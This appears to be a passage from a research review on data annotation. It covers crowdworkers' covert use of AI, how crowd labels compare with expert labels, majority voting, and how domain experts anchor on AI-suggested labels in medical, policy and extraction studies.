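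Platforms now sell their own safeguards against AI use. According to Prolific's own figures, its check for AI-written answers wrongly flags only 0.6% of genuine ones, and its check for AI agents caught all five agents tested. Its refund offer, described in *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, covers only submissions that the agent check flags, so a researcher gets no refund for an agent that the check misses or for a person who consults a chatbot.

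If researchers remove suspected AI users after assigning groups, and only from the unassisted group, the people left there may be more conscientious than those in the assisted group, making the two groups no longer comparable. Screening everyone with a short task before assigning them to groups is safer. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, finds that removing false respondents generally improves polls, but that no single method does so reliably.

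Researchers who can estimate the share of workers who secretly use AI can correct for it by dividing the measured effect by one minus that share. If 40% secretly use AI, a measured gain of 6 points implies a true gain of 10. But if the share could be between 20% and 50%, the true gain could be between 7.5 and 12 points. The correction fails if the AI that workers secretly use is better than the one under test. Watching a smaller group work in person or over video would give a more trustworthy baseline.

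### Are domain experts less likely to use AI?

The only figure here on people with professional expertise comes from Velutharambath and colleagues' survey of 155 researchers. Nine of them (5.8%) said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the questionnaire. Nobody had asked them not to, and the questionnaire was about this problem. If they were as reluctant to admit it as the AI users in the 2023 experiment, the true share would be about 16%.

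This is weak evidence about doctors or engineers who label data, but it gives no reason to assume that experts don't use chatbots. Experts may feel less need for help with material they understand, and those with a professional reputation have more to lose if someone catches them. But their tasks are often long and difficult, which makes a chatbot more useful to them than to someone sorting phone complaints. Habit also matters, since people in the 2023 experiment who often used ChatGPT in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to use it for the task. Many professionals now use such tools every day.

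Secret AI use could also do more damage in a study of experts, because such studies are small. If three of 15 unassisted radiologists check their answers with an AI as good as the one being tested, the measured effect shrinks by a fifth. Researchers who recruit experts online therefore need the same precautions as those who recruit crowdworkers, and must also verify the experts' identities. Supervision may be easier, since researchers can feasibly watch 30 specialists work over video, but not 3,000 crowdworkers.

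## How close do crowdworkers' labels come to experts' labels?

On simple language tasks, the combined labels of a few crowdworkers can match an expert's. On tasks that need specialist knowledge, their labels are often worse than an expert's, and recruiting more workers doesn't help if most of them misunderstand the material in the same way. The size of this gap limits how much AI assistance can improve crowdworkers' labels. Experts also disagree with each other, so a crowdworker who disagrees with an expert isn't always wrong.

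### When a few crowdworkers matched an expert

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) had Mechanical Turk workers repeat five language tasks that experts had already done. Workers rated the emotions in headlines and the similarity of words. They also judged whether one sentence followed from another, which of two events came first, and which sense of "president" a passage used. Ten workers labelled each item, and the 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

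In the headline task, people scored 100 headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. One expert's scores had an average correlation of 0.58 with the other experts' scores, compared with 0.43 for one worker's scores. When several workers' scores were combined into an average, it took four workers on average to match one expert. Anger took two workers and surprise took nine, while for fear even ten workers fell just short.

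Workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority answer of ten workers matched the reference label 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with each other on 91% and 96% of items in parts of the same collection. When workers chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages, the majority answer differed from the reference label on only one. An expert had wrongly marked "the Egyptian president" as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers disagreed.

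Snow and colleagues chose tasks they thought non-experts would find natural and easy to learn. Any fluent reader can, for example, tell a head of state from a company executive. Their result therefore supports using crowdworkers to label material like IBM's customer messages, but it has little bearing on labeling medical scans.

### What majority voting can and can't fix

On a yes-or-no question, majority voting improves accuracy if annotators make their mistakes independently and are right more often than wrong. With many possible labels, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes, as long as the wrong votes are spread across the other labels.

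If five independent voters are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five voters are right.

In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, annotators caught 82% of errors that looked like typos and 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules. Using these figures as each voter's chance of being right gives:

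| Each voter is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 82% of the time | 96% | more than 99% |
| 31% of the time | 18% | 6% |

Majority voting removes isolated mistakes, because three out of five annotators will rarely overlook the same wrong digit. But it reinforces misunderstandings that most annotators share. If most of them think that a figure for some of a company's sites is the company's total, adding more annotators makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

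Treating a group's average as everyone's chance on every item is a simplification. The 31% could be the average for an equal mix of errors that 60% of people catch and errors that only 2% catch. A majority of five would then catch 34% of the errors overall, including about two-thirds of the first kind and almost none of the second. The 82% could likewise be the average for an equal mix of errors that everyone catches and errors that 64% catch, in which case the majority would catch 87% instead of 96%.

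Annotators do sometimes share a misunderstanding. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), students labeled the opinions in German restaurant reviews. They were supposed to label only the aspects that a sentence mentioned, such as food or service, but two of them marked every unmentioned aspect as "neutral". The final label was the majority vote of three students, so if those two had worked on the same batch, they would have outvoted a third who had understood the instructions.

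Researchers can also give better annotators more influence. Snow and colleagues used examples with expert labels to measure each worker's reliability. In the simplest version of their method, a worker with accuracy a gets a vote with the weight

log(a ÷ (1 − a))

A worker who is right 90% of the time then counts more than five times as much as one who is right 60% of the time, and a worker who is right half the time is given no weight. A fuller version, which also corrected for workers' bias towards particular answers, raised accuracy by about four points on the sentence task and three on the event-ordering task.

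Voting also reduces how much an AI assistant can improve accuracy. If suggestions raise each annotator's accuracy from 82% to 90%, the accuracy of a majority of five rises only from 96% to 99%. Even this gain assumes that the annotators' mistakes stay independent, which is unlikely when they all see the same suggestions. An experiment that scores individual labels can therefore show a larger benefit than a project that combines labels would get.

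### Where crowdworkers and specialists differed

Translation is a harder test, because a fluent sentence can still misrepresent the original. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, collected ratings of ten translations of the same texts in each of two language pairs. Most came from systems in a 2020 competition, but a few were by human translators. Crowdworkers and professional translators rated them on the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for a perfect translation. These are some of the results for Chinese to English:

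| Translation | Crowdworkers' score and rank | Professionals' score and rank |
|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |
| Online-B (machine) | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) |

The professionals ranked both human translations well above every machine translation, while the crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and saw little difference between most of the translations.

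Each passage had three professional ratings but only one from a crowdworker, so the crowd's scores were noisier. But noise doesn't explain why the gap was missing from the crowd's scores. With 2,000 passages and a standard deviation of one point between ratings, the margin of error on the difference between two translations would be about 0.06 points. The professionals scored Human B 0.26 points above the best machine, and a gap that large would have been obvious in the crowd's scores if the crowdworkers had noticed it. More ratings would have made the estimate of the crowd's opinion more precise, but wouldn't have brought that opinion closer to the professionals'.

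The two groups agreed much better on translations from English to German, where the correlation between their rankings was 0.94, compared with 0.33 for Chinese to English. The main exception was a human translation that deliberately paraphrased the text. Professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine, and crowdworkers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. The crowdworkers were also more lenient, giving the worst German translation 4.85, while the professionals gave it 3.32.

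The paper is better known for showing that the competition's official rankings differed sharply from the professionals' rankings. That difference is weaker evidence about crowdworkers, because researchers and translators produced the official English–German ratings, and the Chinese–English raters compared each translation with a human translation instead of the Chinese original.

In medicine, too, the gap depends on how much specialist knowledge the question needs. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faulty images in a dermatology collection, compared medical crowdworkers with three dermatologists, each with more than five years of practice. The two groups agreed on 96% of images when checking whether an image was off-topic or nearly identical to another. They agreed on only 67% when judging whether an image's existing label was wrong, which probably requires medical training.

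### Language models against crowdworkers

In 2023, researchers also began to ask whether language models could label better than crowdworkers. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers with the Masters title label 6,183 tweets and news articles using the same instructions. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average, and its labels cost about a thirtieth as much.

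Trained political science students provided the reference labels, and the researchers scored only texts on which two students had agreed. Two crowdworkers labelled each text, but the researchers didn't combine their labels, so they compared ChatGPT with individual workers. Pairs of workers agreed 56% of the time, compared with 79% for the students. Repeated runs of ChatGPT agreed on 91–97% of texts, but runs can agree because they make the same mistake.

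He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, objected that such studies had run the crowd work badly by relying on the Masters title, keeping careless workers on, and judging workers individually instead of by their combined labels. For a fairer test, they recruited 415 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a paid qualification task. The workers sorted 3,177 pieces of biomedical abstracts into five categories, such as "Method" and "Finding". The researchers collected 20 labels per piece on each of two interfaces and dropped the weakest workers after each batch. A pathologist provided the reference labels.

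| Labels from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most individual workers | 20–30% |
| Majority of 20 workers | 44–48% |
| Best way of combining workers' labels | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | 83.6% |
| A computer scientist who knew the categories well | 85.9% |
| Best way of combining GPT-4's and workers' labels | 87.5% |

Guessing at random among five categories gives 20%, so many workers did little better than chance. The most accurate method of combining the workers' labels excluded the workers the researchers had dropped and weighted the rest by their estimated reliability. It starts with a provisional label for each piece and checks how often each worker matches these labels. It then gives more weight to the workers who match most often, recalculates the labels, and repeats until the labels stop changing. This needs no expert labels, but if most workers share a misunderstanding, the method will treat them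 as the reliable ones.

The 81.5% is also a best case. He and colleagues tried 48 combinations of interface, treatment of dropped workers and voting method, and a project without expert labels like their pathologist's couldn't have known which was best. With the same interface and workers, six of the eight voting methods scored below 70%. The results support their point that good crowd work depends on managing workers well and combining their labels carefully, but suggest that most projects would do worse than 81.5%.

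These figures imply very different amounts of room for AI assistance to improve labels. A worker who scored 30% alone could have gained more than 50 points by accepting every GPT-4 label without checking it. The best combined crowd labels scored only about four points below the computer scientist's, which He and colleagues treated as a rough ceiling for non-specialists.

Both ChatGPT's 2023 version and GPT-4 are now long out of date. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared 13 models released between 2024 and 2026 with 165 crowdworkers from CloudResearch Connect. The third group was the three researchers themselves, who are PhD students with training in political science. All of them followed the same instructions for 14 tasks taken from published political science studies. Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's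 alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha with each other was 0.61. All the models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the students. On the other seven tasks, the students' average was 0.28 and the models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. On both sets of tasks, the crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the recent models did. However, half the texts in the crowdworkers' sample were the ones the models disagreed on most.

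Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, 2026) had 34 Masters workers on Mechanical Turk label election posts in September 2025. The best sets of workers' labels reached an average alpha of 0.62, and the best combinations of models reached 0.70. This comparison included no expert labels, so it measures only consistency.

### How often experts disagree

Most of these accuracy figures measure agreement with an expert or a trained annotator, who can also be wrong. Suppose that an expert's answers to a yes-or-no question are right 90% of the time, and so are a crowdworker's. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

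0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The crowdworker would score 82% despite being right 90% of the time. Even someone who never made a mistake would score only 90%.

Experts agree most when a written definition determines the label. In *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), two finance experts checked labels on financial data against international accounting definitions. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was between 0.74 and 0.88 on four tasks. Both experts were reviewing the same existing labels, which may have made them agree more than if they had labeled the data from scratch.

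Professional translators agreed less with one another. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English among the professionals used by Freitag and colleagues. On similar sets of Chinese texts, the strictest translator's average error score was 1.8 times the most lenient one's.

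The dermatologists in *CleanPatrick* apparently had trouble agreeing too. Alpha was about 0.60 for off-topic images, with a wide margin of error because such images were rare, and lower for wrong labels. A common threshold for reliable data is 0.667. Some of the 33% of cases in which crowdworkers and dermatologists differed may therefore reflect doubt among the dermatologists.

Some of this disagreement comes from ambiguous texts. In a sample of 200 crowd labels that differed from the pathologist's, He and colleagues judged about a third of the texts to be ambiguous. The share was 41% for GPT-4's labels.

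Unclear instructions can affect agreement as much as the material does. The political science students' alpha ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. The students had deliberately not discussed the tasks beforehand, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. When Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer rules for one task, the students' alpha on the same texts rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

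Even experienced annotators can disagree often on hard tasks. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports on professional annotators with degrees and at least two years' experience. At least four of them chose the same label for 90% of items on the easiest task but only 45% on the hardest.

The rate at which crowdworkers agree with experts means little without the rate at which experts agree with each other. If crowdworkers match experts on 67% of items and experts match each other on 70%, the crowdworkers are doing nearly as well as another expert would. If experts instead match each other on 95%, there is a large gap for training or AI assistance to close.

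### Non-experts who check an AI's output

Even when a task needs expertise, experts may not have to label everything. *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting* (Beck, Steinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of greenhouse gas emissions from 139 company reports. GPT-4 extracted the figures, and two non-experts independently checked each report, corrected mistakes and added missing values. If they agreed on every entry and flagged nothing as unclear, the researchers accepted their answers.

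This settled 83 reports, or 60%, without an expert. The other 56 went to two pairs of experts, who agreed completely on 28. All four experts then discussed the remaining 28. In 97% of cases, the experts agreed with at least one non-expert's value. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that includes this study, concludes that non-experts who check a language model's labels can greatly reduce the need for experts. It reports similar savings on satellite images, especially when researchers used the model's stated uncertainty.

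The non-experts were project members rather than crowdworkers, and they had attended two training sessions and received feedback on practice work. The task may also have been easier than it sounds, since 69 of the 139 reports contained no emissions figures that met the project's rules. The experts could see the non-experts' answers before giving their own, which may have raised the 97% figure.

A more serious weakness is that the team assumed that two non-experts who agreed were right. Both had seen the same figures from GPT-4 and could have accepted the same mistake. If each missed 69% of the errors that require an understanding of the rules, as the crowdworkers in the emissions experiment did, both would miss 0.69², or 48%, of them. Both would miss only 3% of the errors that look like typos. Training should have lowered both rates, but the method is still most likely to miss the errors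 that a project needs experts to catch.

Experts could test this by checking a random sample of the reports on which the non-experts agreed. The sample would have to be fairly large, because even if the experts found no mistakes in 20 reports, the non-experts could still be wrong about up to about 14% of all the reports they agreed on.

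## How do domain experts use AI-suggested labels?

Domain experts reject most of the wrong labels that an AI suggests, but their answers still move towards the AI's, and they can overlook what it leaves out. They also worked faster with suggestions in most studies. The evidence comes from small groups of participants, many of them students or junior staff, and none of the studies below gave the same task to crowdworkers.

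### Marking medical terms in patient notes

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 clinicians from nine US institutions to mark the medical terms in patient notes and match each one to a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. One example reads "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC. Will dc". The annotator has to notice that "carbo" is a term, know that it means the cancer drug carboplatin, and work out that "dc" here means "discontinue" the drug, not "discharge" the patient.

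Annotators in this task can also fail to mark a term, a mistake that wasn't possible in IBM's task because every message needed exactly one label.

Each participant spent about eight hours on the task in two stages, the first testing label recommendations and the second testing pre-annotation. In both, the researchers gave some participants worse suggestions than others to see whether they would notice.

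### When the right label is missing from the list

In the first stage, participants highlighted a term and then either picked one of ten suggested concepts or searched the vocabulary. Six people saw the model's normal list, which included a right concept 83% of the time. Seven saw a list that included one only 73% of the time, because the researchers had removed the right concept for some terms. Five people saw no list and always had to search.

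| How often participants searched further | Normal list | Weakened list |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists included the right concept | 17% | 17% |
| The model had missed the right concept | 85% | 82% |
| Only the normal list included the right concept | 15% | 73% |

Participants were good at telling when the list had failed. They also labelled faster with it, taking a median of three seconds per term instead of six. The median participant with the normal list got 80% of the terms right, compared with 76% for those without a list, but the difference was not statistically significant.

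Annotators did worse when the researchers removed a concept that the model normally suggested. Those given the weakened list searched for these terms less often than for terms the model had missed by itself, and labelled only 53% of them correctly, compared with 76% in the other two groups. Some accepted a similar but incorrect concept, such as labelling "echo" as ultrasonography instead of echocardiogram.

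The skipped searches are nearly enough to explain the gap. People without a list always searched, and they got 76% of these terms right. If people with the weakened list did as well when they searched and always failed when they didn't, they would get 0.73 × 0.76, or 55%, right. Participants seem to have learned which terms the software usually handled and checked those less carefully.

### When the label is already filled in

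The same people then worked on new notes containing 449 terms, 76% of which the software had pre-annotated. It marked the right text each time, but gave the wrong concept for 15% of them. Some participants also saw whether the software had high or low confidence in each label. Others saw extra marks on text that wasn't a medical term, and a small group had no pre-annotation.

Participants accepted more than 99% of the fully correct suggestions. When only the concept was wrong, the median participant accepted the suggestion 17% of the time, with individual rates ranging from 8% to 58%. The confidence flags made no noticeable difference.

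Many participants accepted some of the same wrong suggestions. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. Ten participants accepted it, though they could have opened the definition with one click. Participants who saw the extra marks kept about a third of them. Two of the five kept a mark on "conditions. Exam", which runs across two sentences and which nobody in the other groups had marked.

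Pre-annotation saved little time on choosing labels. People took about two seconds less when the suggestion was right and about five seconds more when the concept was wrong. With 85% of the concepts right, the average saving is 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 5, or about one second per suggestion. Pre-annotation would therefore slow people down if fewer than about 71% of the concepts were right. These estimates exclude any time saved on finding the terms.

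### Terms that the software left out

Pre-annotation most clearly hurt participants' work on the terms the software hadn't marked. The median participant with pre-annotation marked 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for the median participant without it. The gap was widest for compound terms such as "RV thrombus", a blood clot in the heart's right ventricle. Everyone without pre-annotation marked that term, but only 46% of those with it did.

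The overall score hides this loss, because people working alone also miss some of the terms that the software would have marked. They found about 89% of those, while people with pre-annotation kept nearly all of them. The shares of all 449 terms that each group marked are then roughly

with pre-annotation: 0.76 × 0.99 + 0.24 × 0.58 ≈ 0.89

without: 0.76 × 0.89 + 0.24 × 0.74 ≈ 0.85

Pre-annotation helped people find about 34 additional terms but caused them to miss about 17 that they would have found without it, so a project team that checked only the total would see an improvement.

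Participants didn't notice the change. In the exit survey, all of them said that pre-annotation had made it easier to mark the remaining terms. One wrote that they had double-checked for unmarked parts, but they had marked 63% of these harder terms in the first stage and only 37% in the second. Experts' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether suggestions make them less thorough.

More skilled people weren't clearly less susceptible either. The person who accepted 58% of the wrong concepts had been more accurate than average for their group in the first stage, and the person who accepted 8% had found fewer terms than average. Levy and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between people's earlier performance and how much worse they did on the unmarked terms. But with about 14 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The study provides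 no evidence that skill protects people, but it is too small to rule that out.

### How omissions reach later models

A model trained on annotated notes also learns from the text that nobody marked. If annotators leave "RV thrombus" unmarked, it becomes a training example of text that isn't a medical term. The next model is then less likely to mark it when pre-annotating the next set of notes, so the annotators again see no suggestion there.

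Suppose the training notes contain 1,000 terms that the first model misses. At the median rates in the study, annotators without pre-annotation would leave 260 of them unmarked, and annotators with it would leave 420. The next model's training data would then have over 60% more missing labels among the terms where correct labels would help most. Levy and colleagues warn of this feedback loop, but they didn't train a model on the participants' labels, so its size in practice is unknown.

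Omissions also flatter the software when the same labels serve as reference labels. The software found 76% of the terms. Someone who measured it against the labels of people who had used its pre-annotation would get

(0.76 × 0.99) ÷ (0.76 × 0.99 + 0.24 × 0.58) ≈ 0.84

because terms that both the software and the people missed drop out of the calculation. Labels from people without pre-annotation would give 79%, which is closer to the truth.

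One remedy is to let people work alone first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what people's messages reveal about them, annotators saw a language model's labels only after making their own judgements. The model's labels still included examples that they had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. This order keeps the AI from influencing people's first judgements, but it loses much of the time saving because people do the whole job before the AI helps.

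### How much weight can the clinical study bear?

Levy and colleagues call their participants clinicians and domain experts, but 14 of the 18 were still third- or fourth-year medical students. The other four had graduated. They knew far more medicine than a typical crowdworker, but the results may not hold for experienced doctors. They were also new to the annotation rules, which they learned in a 30-minute presentation and a short tutorial. Their answers had no real consequences, so they may have been less careful than they would be with a real patient's record.

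The groups were very small. Only three people worked without pre-annotation in the second stage, so their median of 74% is one person's score. The four listed groups total 17 people, one fewer than took part.

Comparing each person's results across the two stages gives stronger evidence. The share of these harder terms that people marked fell by 12 points on average among those who received pre-annotation and rose by four among those who didn't. Only one of the 14 people with pre-annotation improved. If pre-annotation had no effect and each person was equally likely to improve or get worse, the chance of at most one improving would be less than one in a thousand. Tiredness could also lower everyone's second score, and results from only three people without pre-annotation are weak evidence against that.

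### Experts also anchor on ambiguous labels

Topic labels leave more room for interpretation than medical terms, which usually have a right answer. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts labelled interviews about AI policy in India. They first decided which topics the labels should cover. Two worked from the interviews alone and agreed on 27 topics. The other two also saw 22 topics suggested by GPT-4 and agreed on 12, after mostly grouping or removing its suggestions instead of adding their own.

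All four then settled on a final list of 20. GPT-4 had missed five of these entirely, including "Policing & Surveillance", which the experts firmly defended. This resembles the omissions in the clinical study, but each expert had read a different interview, so some topics may have been more prominent in the interviews that the unassisted pair read.

The second task is better evidence. The experts assigned the 20 topics to paragraphs in four new interviews. For each interview, one expert saw GPT-4's suggestions and another did not. Average agreement with GPT-4, corrected for chance, was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them, and the difference was in the same direction for every interview. Choi and colleagues conclude that the experts anchored on the suggestions. The study had no independent reference labels, so it does not show how many of the changes were mistakes.

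The same paper reports that suggestions raised the experts' average speed from 96 to 225 words a minute. That average leaves out one of the four experts, whose work was repeatedly interrupted and who was slower with suggestions (208 words a minute) than without them (251). Including this person would cut the gain from 133% to about 64%.

A follow-up, *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), repeated the method in education research and added a warning about anchoring. Six analysts labelled school improvement plans. Their agreement with the AI was 55% when they worked alone and 73% when they saw its suggestions. It was only slightly lower, at 71%, when the researchers also told them to be sceptical.

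Suggestions saved no detectable time when analysts drew up the list of topics. In the second task, analysts who received the warning assigned topics faster, at 90 words a minute compared with 74 for those working alone. But everyone did the condition with the warning last, so they may have become faster through practice.

Akter and colleagues also found no significant change in how often analysts used each topic, and inferred that the analysts didn't rely on the AI too much. But analysts can use a topic equally often and still apply it to different passages. Suppose an analyst and the AI each apply "Attendance" to ten passages, five of them the same. If the analyst sees the AI's suggestions and swaps three of their own choices for three of the AI's, the two now agree on eight passages, but the analyst has still used the topic ten times. The estimates were also imprecise. Analysts working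 alone applied "Academic Assessments" to about 20% of passages, and the margin of error on the effect of suggestions was about 13 percentage points.

### Faster extraction, with mixed evidence on accuracy

Experts seem to save more time when they have to find specific facts in long documents. The Global Terrorism Database, for example, records details such as the country, weapon and number of deaths for each attack. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database's annotators took 25% less time when they could see suggestions from GPT-4o mini. The study covered nine details for 212 sets of news articles.

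The annotators adopted 60% of the suggested details according to the abstract, or two-thirds according to the main text. They chose the suggested country 92% of the time but the suggested location only about 40% of the time, because the instructions defined "location" loosely. Annotators who couldn't see the suggestions gave the suggested answer in more than 55% of cases, so the annotators who saw them would probably have agreed with most of the adopted suggestions anyway.

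Gu and colleagues report agreement but not how often annotators adopted a wrong detail. This omission matters because most of the models they tested tended to invent missing facts. When an article gave no casualty figure, for example, the models usually supplied one instead of marking it as unavailable.

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cancer research trial that measured time and accuracy. Sixteen research coordinators and one nurse recorded side effects of immunotherapy from patient notes. Each person worked on some notes alone and on others with labels filled in by an AI, which also highlighted the passages it had relied on. The researchers randomised the order.

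| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per note | 428 seconds | 242 seconds |
| Notes with all six current severity grades right | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| Individual current grades that were right | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Agreement on grades (alpha), first set of notes | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on grades (alpha), second set of notes | 0.51 | 0.82 |

Agreement rose much more than accuracy. With AI, the staff still got about a fifth of the individual grades wrong, so they probably often agreed on the same wrong grade. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate greater consistency from complacency. Part of the time saving may come from the software's design, because people working without AI used a spreadsheet while the assisted group had a purpose-built screen with keyboard shortcuts.

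*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains in accuracy, from tests in which 16 clinicians and researchers used an AI to review medical studies. With its help, they found 81% of the relevant studies instead of 78%, in 21% less time. Their accuracy in extracting data from papers rose from 80% to 85%, and the extraction took 27% less time.

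AI reduced omissions in reviews of eye surgery records. *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* reports accuracy of 82% for manual review and 97% with AI. In 78% of the cases where the AI and the first human review disagreed about complications, the AI had correctly found something the review missed. People working alone also miss things, so pre-annotation can reduce omissions overall if the AI finds nearly everything. The software in the clinical study did not, leaving 24% of the terms unmarked.

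Experts may also anchor less when strict definitions settle the answer. In *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists labelled 893 cancer reports with an AI draft, and labelled 196 of them without the draft as well. Their agreement with each other hardly changed, which Chow and colleagues take as evidence against systematic anchoring. The labels followed standard cancer-reporting rules, which leave less to interpretation than policy topics do. However, the pathologists co-wrote the paper, and they may have remembered some reports from one round to the next.

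There is less evidence from law. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) describes a study by Gray and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 suggested labels for sentences from court opinions about traffic stops in drug cases. The annotators worked faster without getting worse results, and they didn't completely rely on the model.

Some of the largest reported time savings lack a proper comparison. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) reports that two special-education experts needed 2.8 minutes per case with AI drafts, 90% less than the 30 minutes given for working without them. But the 30 minutes is a flat figure that looks like an estimate. The experts kept 64% of the AI's entries unchanged.

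### Are experts different from crowdworkers?

The table sets some of these results beside those from IBM's customer messages and the New York conversations.

| | Crowdworkers | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Time with suggestions | 3–6% less (IBM); more (New York) | No clear change (Akter and colleagues); 25% less (Gu and colleagues); 43% less (Gallifant and colleagues) |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 11% and 26% (IBM) | 17% (Levy and colleagues) |
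| Agreement with the AI, without and with suggestions | 40% and 81–87%, by majority vote (New York) | 44% and 72% (Choi and colleagues); 55% and 73% (Akter and colleagues) |
| Share missed of what the AI left out, without and with pre-annotation | Not measured | 26% and 42% (Levy and colleagues) |

Experts saved more time in several studies, but their tasks also took longer to begin with. The cancer research staff took seven minutes to review a note without AI, while IBM's workers took nine seconds to label a message. An AI that finds the relevant passage in a long note can save minutes for anyone who understands the passage.

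When suggestions were wrong, the clinicians seem to have been more careful than IBM's workers with the strong assistant but less careful than those with the weak one. The comparison is imperfect, because IBM's workers had label recommendations instead of pre-annotation, and the mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

Schroeder and colleagues suggested in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that experts might anchor less than the crowdworkers in that study did. The topic-labelling studies give little support for this. The experts' agreement with the AI rose by 28 points in one study and 19 in the other. Both are close to the 25-point shift in individual decisions that could explain the crowd's majority vote. The measures differ, so these figures can't show that the two groups anchored equally.

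The word "expert" also covers very different people. The eight "expert annotators" in *AnnoABSA* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling opinions in text, were computer science students who had done that kind of labelling before. Student interns and part-time assistants normally do the coding for the terrorism database, but everyone who annotated for Gu and colleagues had at least a master's degree. A student who has labelled thousands of reviews may make different mistakes from a pathologist who has never used the software.

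The clinical study shows most directly why we can't attribute differences between separate studies to expertise. The same people usually searched further when a list lacked the right concept, but overlooked more terms when the software had already filled in labels. If one team had tested lists on crowdworkers and another pre-filled labels on doctors, a reader comparing the results could easily have concluded that medical training makes people less thorough.

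## Does reliance on AI advice fall as expertise rises?

More experienced people usually accept fewer wrong AI suggestions than less experienced people doing the same task, but in most experiments they still accept many. It is less clear whether less experienced people gain more from AI overall. Most of the evidence comes from medical studies that compare specialists with trainees or with doctors from other fields. Even the least experienced participants knew far more medicine than a typical crowdworker.

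### Is diagnosing an image like labelling it?

A dermatologist who picks one of seven diagnoses for a photographed mole is doing much the same task as an IBM worker who picked one of 21 labels for a message. In both cases, software can suggest an answer, and researchers score the final choice against reference labels.

Medical diagnosis also differs from annotation. Reference labels for a diagnosis can come from a laboratory test of the tissue, which leaves less room to argue about whether a suggestion was wrong. Doctors have practised the task for years, while even an expert annotator has to learn a project's own definitions. A doctor's mistake can also harm a patient, though the answers in these experiments didn't affect any patient's treatment.

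In some of the experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas in pre-annotation, annotators see the AI's label from the start. People who have already committed to an answer may be harder to sway, so these experiments could understate how much a pre-filled label influences annotators.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance with the weight of advice:

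weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees the AI's estimate of 60%, and settles on 45%. The weight given to the advice is (45 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is negative if they moved away from the advice, and undefined if the advice matched their initial estimate.

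A low weight isn't necessarily a good one. If the person's and the AI's errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the AI a weight of

s² ÷ (s² + a²)

where s is the standard deviation of the person's errors and a is that of the AI's. With an AI whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best weight is 0.8 for a novice at 20 points, 0.5 for an expert at 10 and 0.2 for an expert at 5. Reliance therefore ought to fall as skill rises, but it can fall too far. An expert who is only as accurate as the AI and gives it a weight of 0.2 ends up with errors of 8.2 points instead of the 7.1 that equal weighting would achieve.

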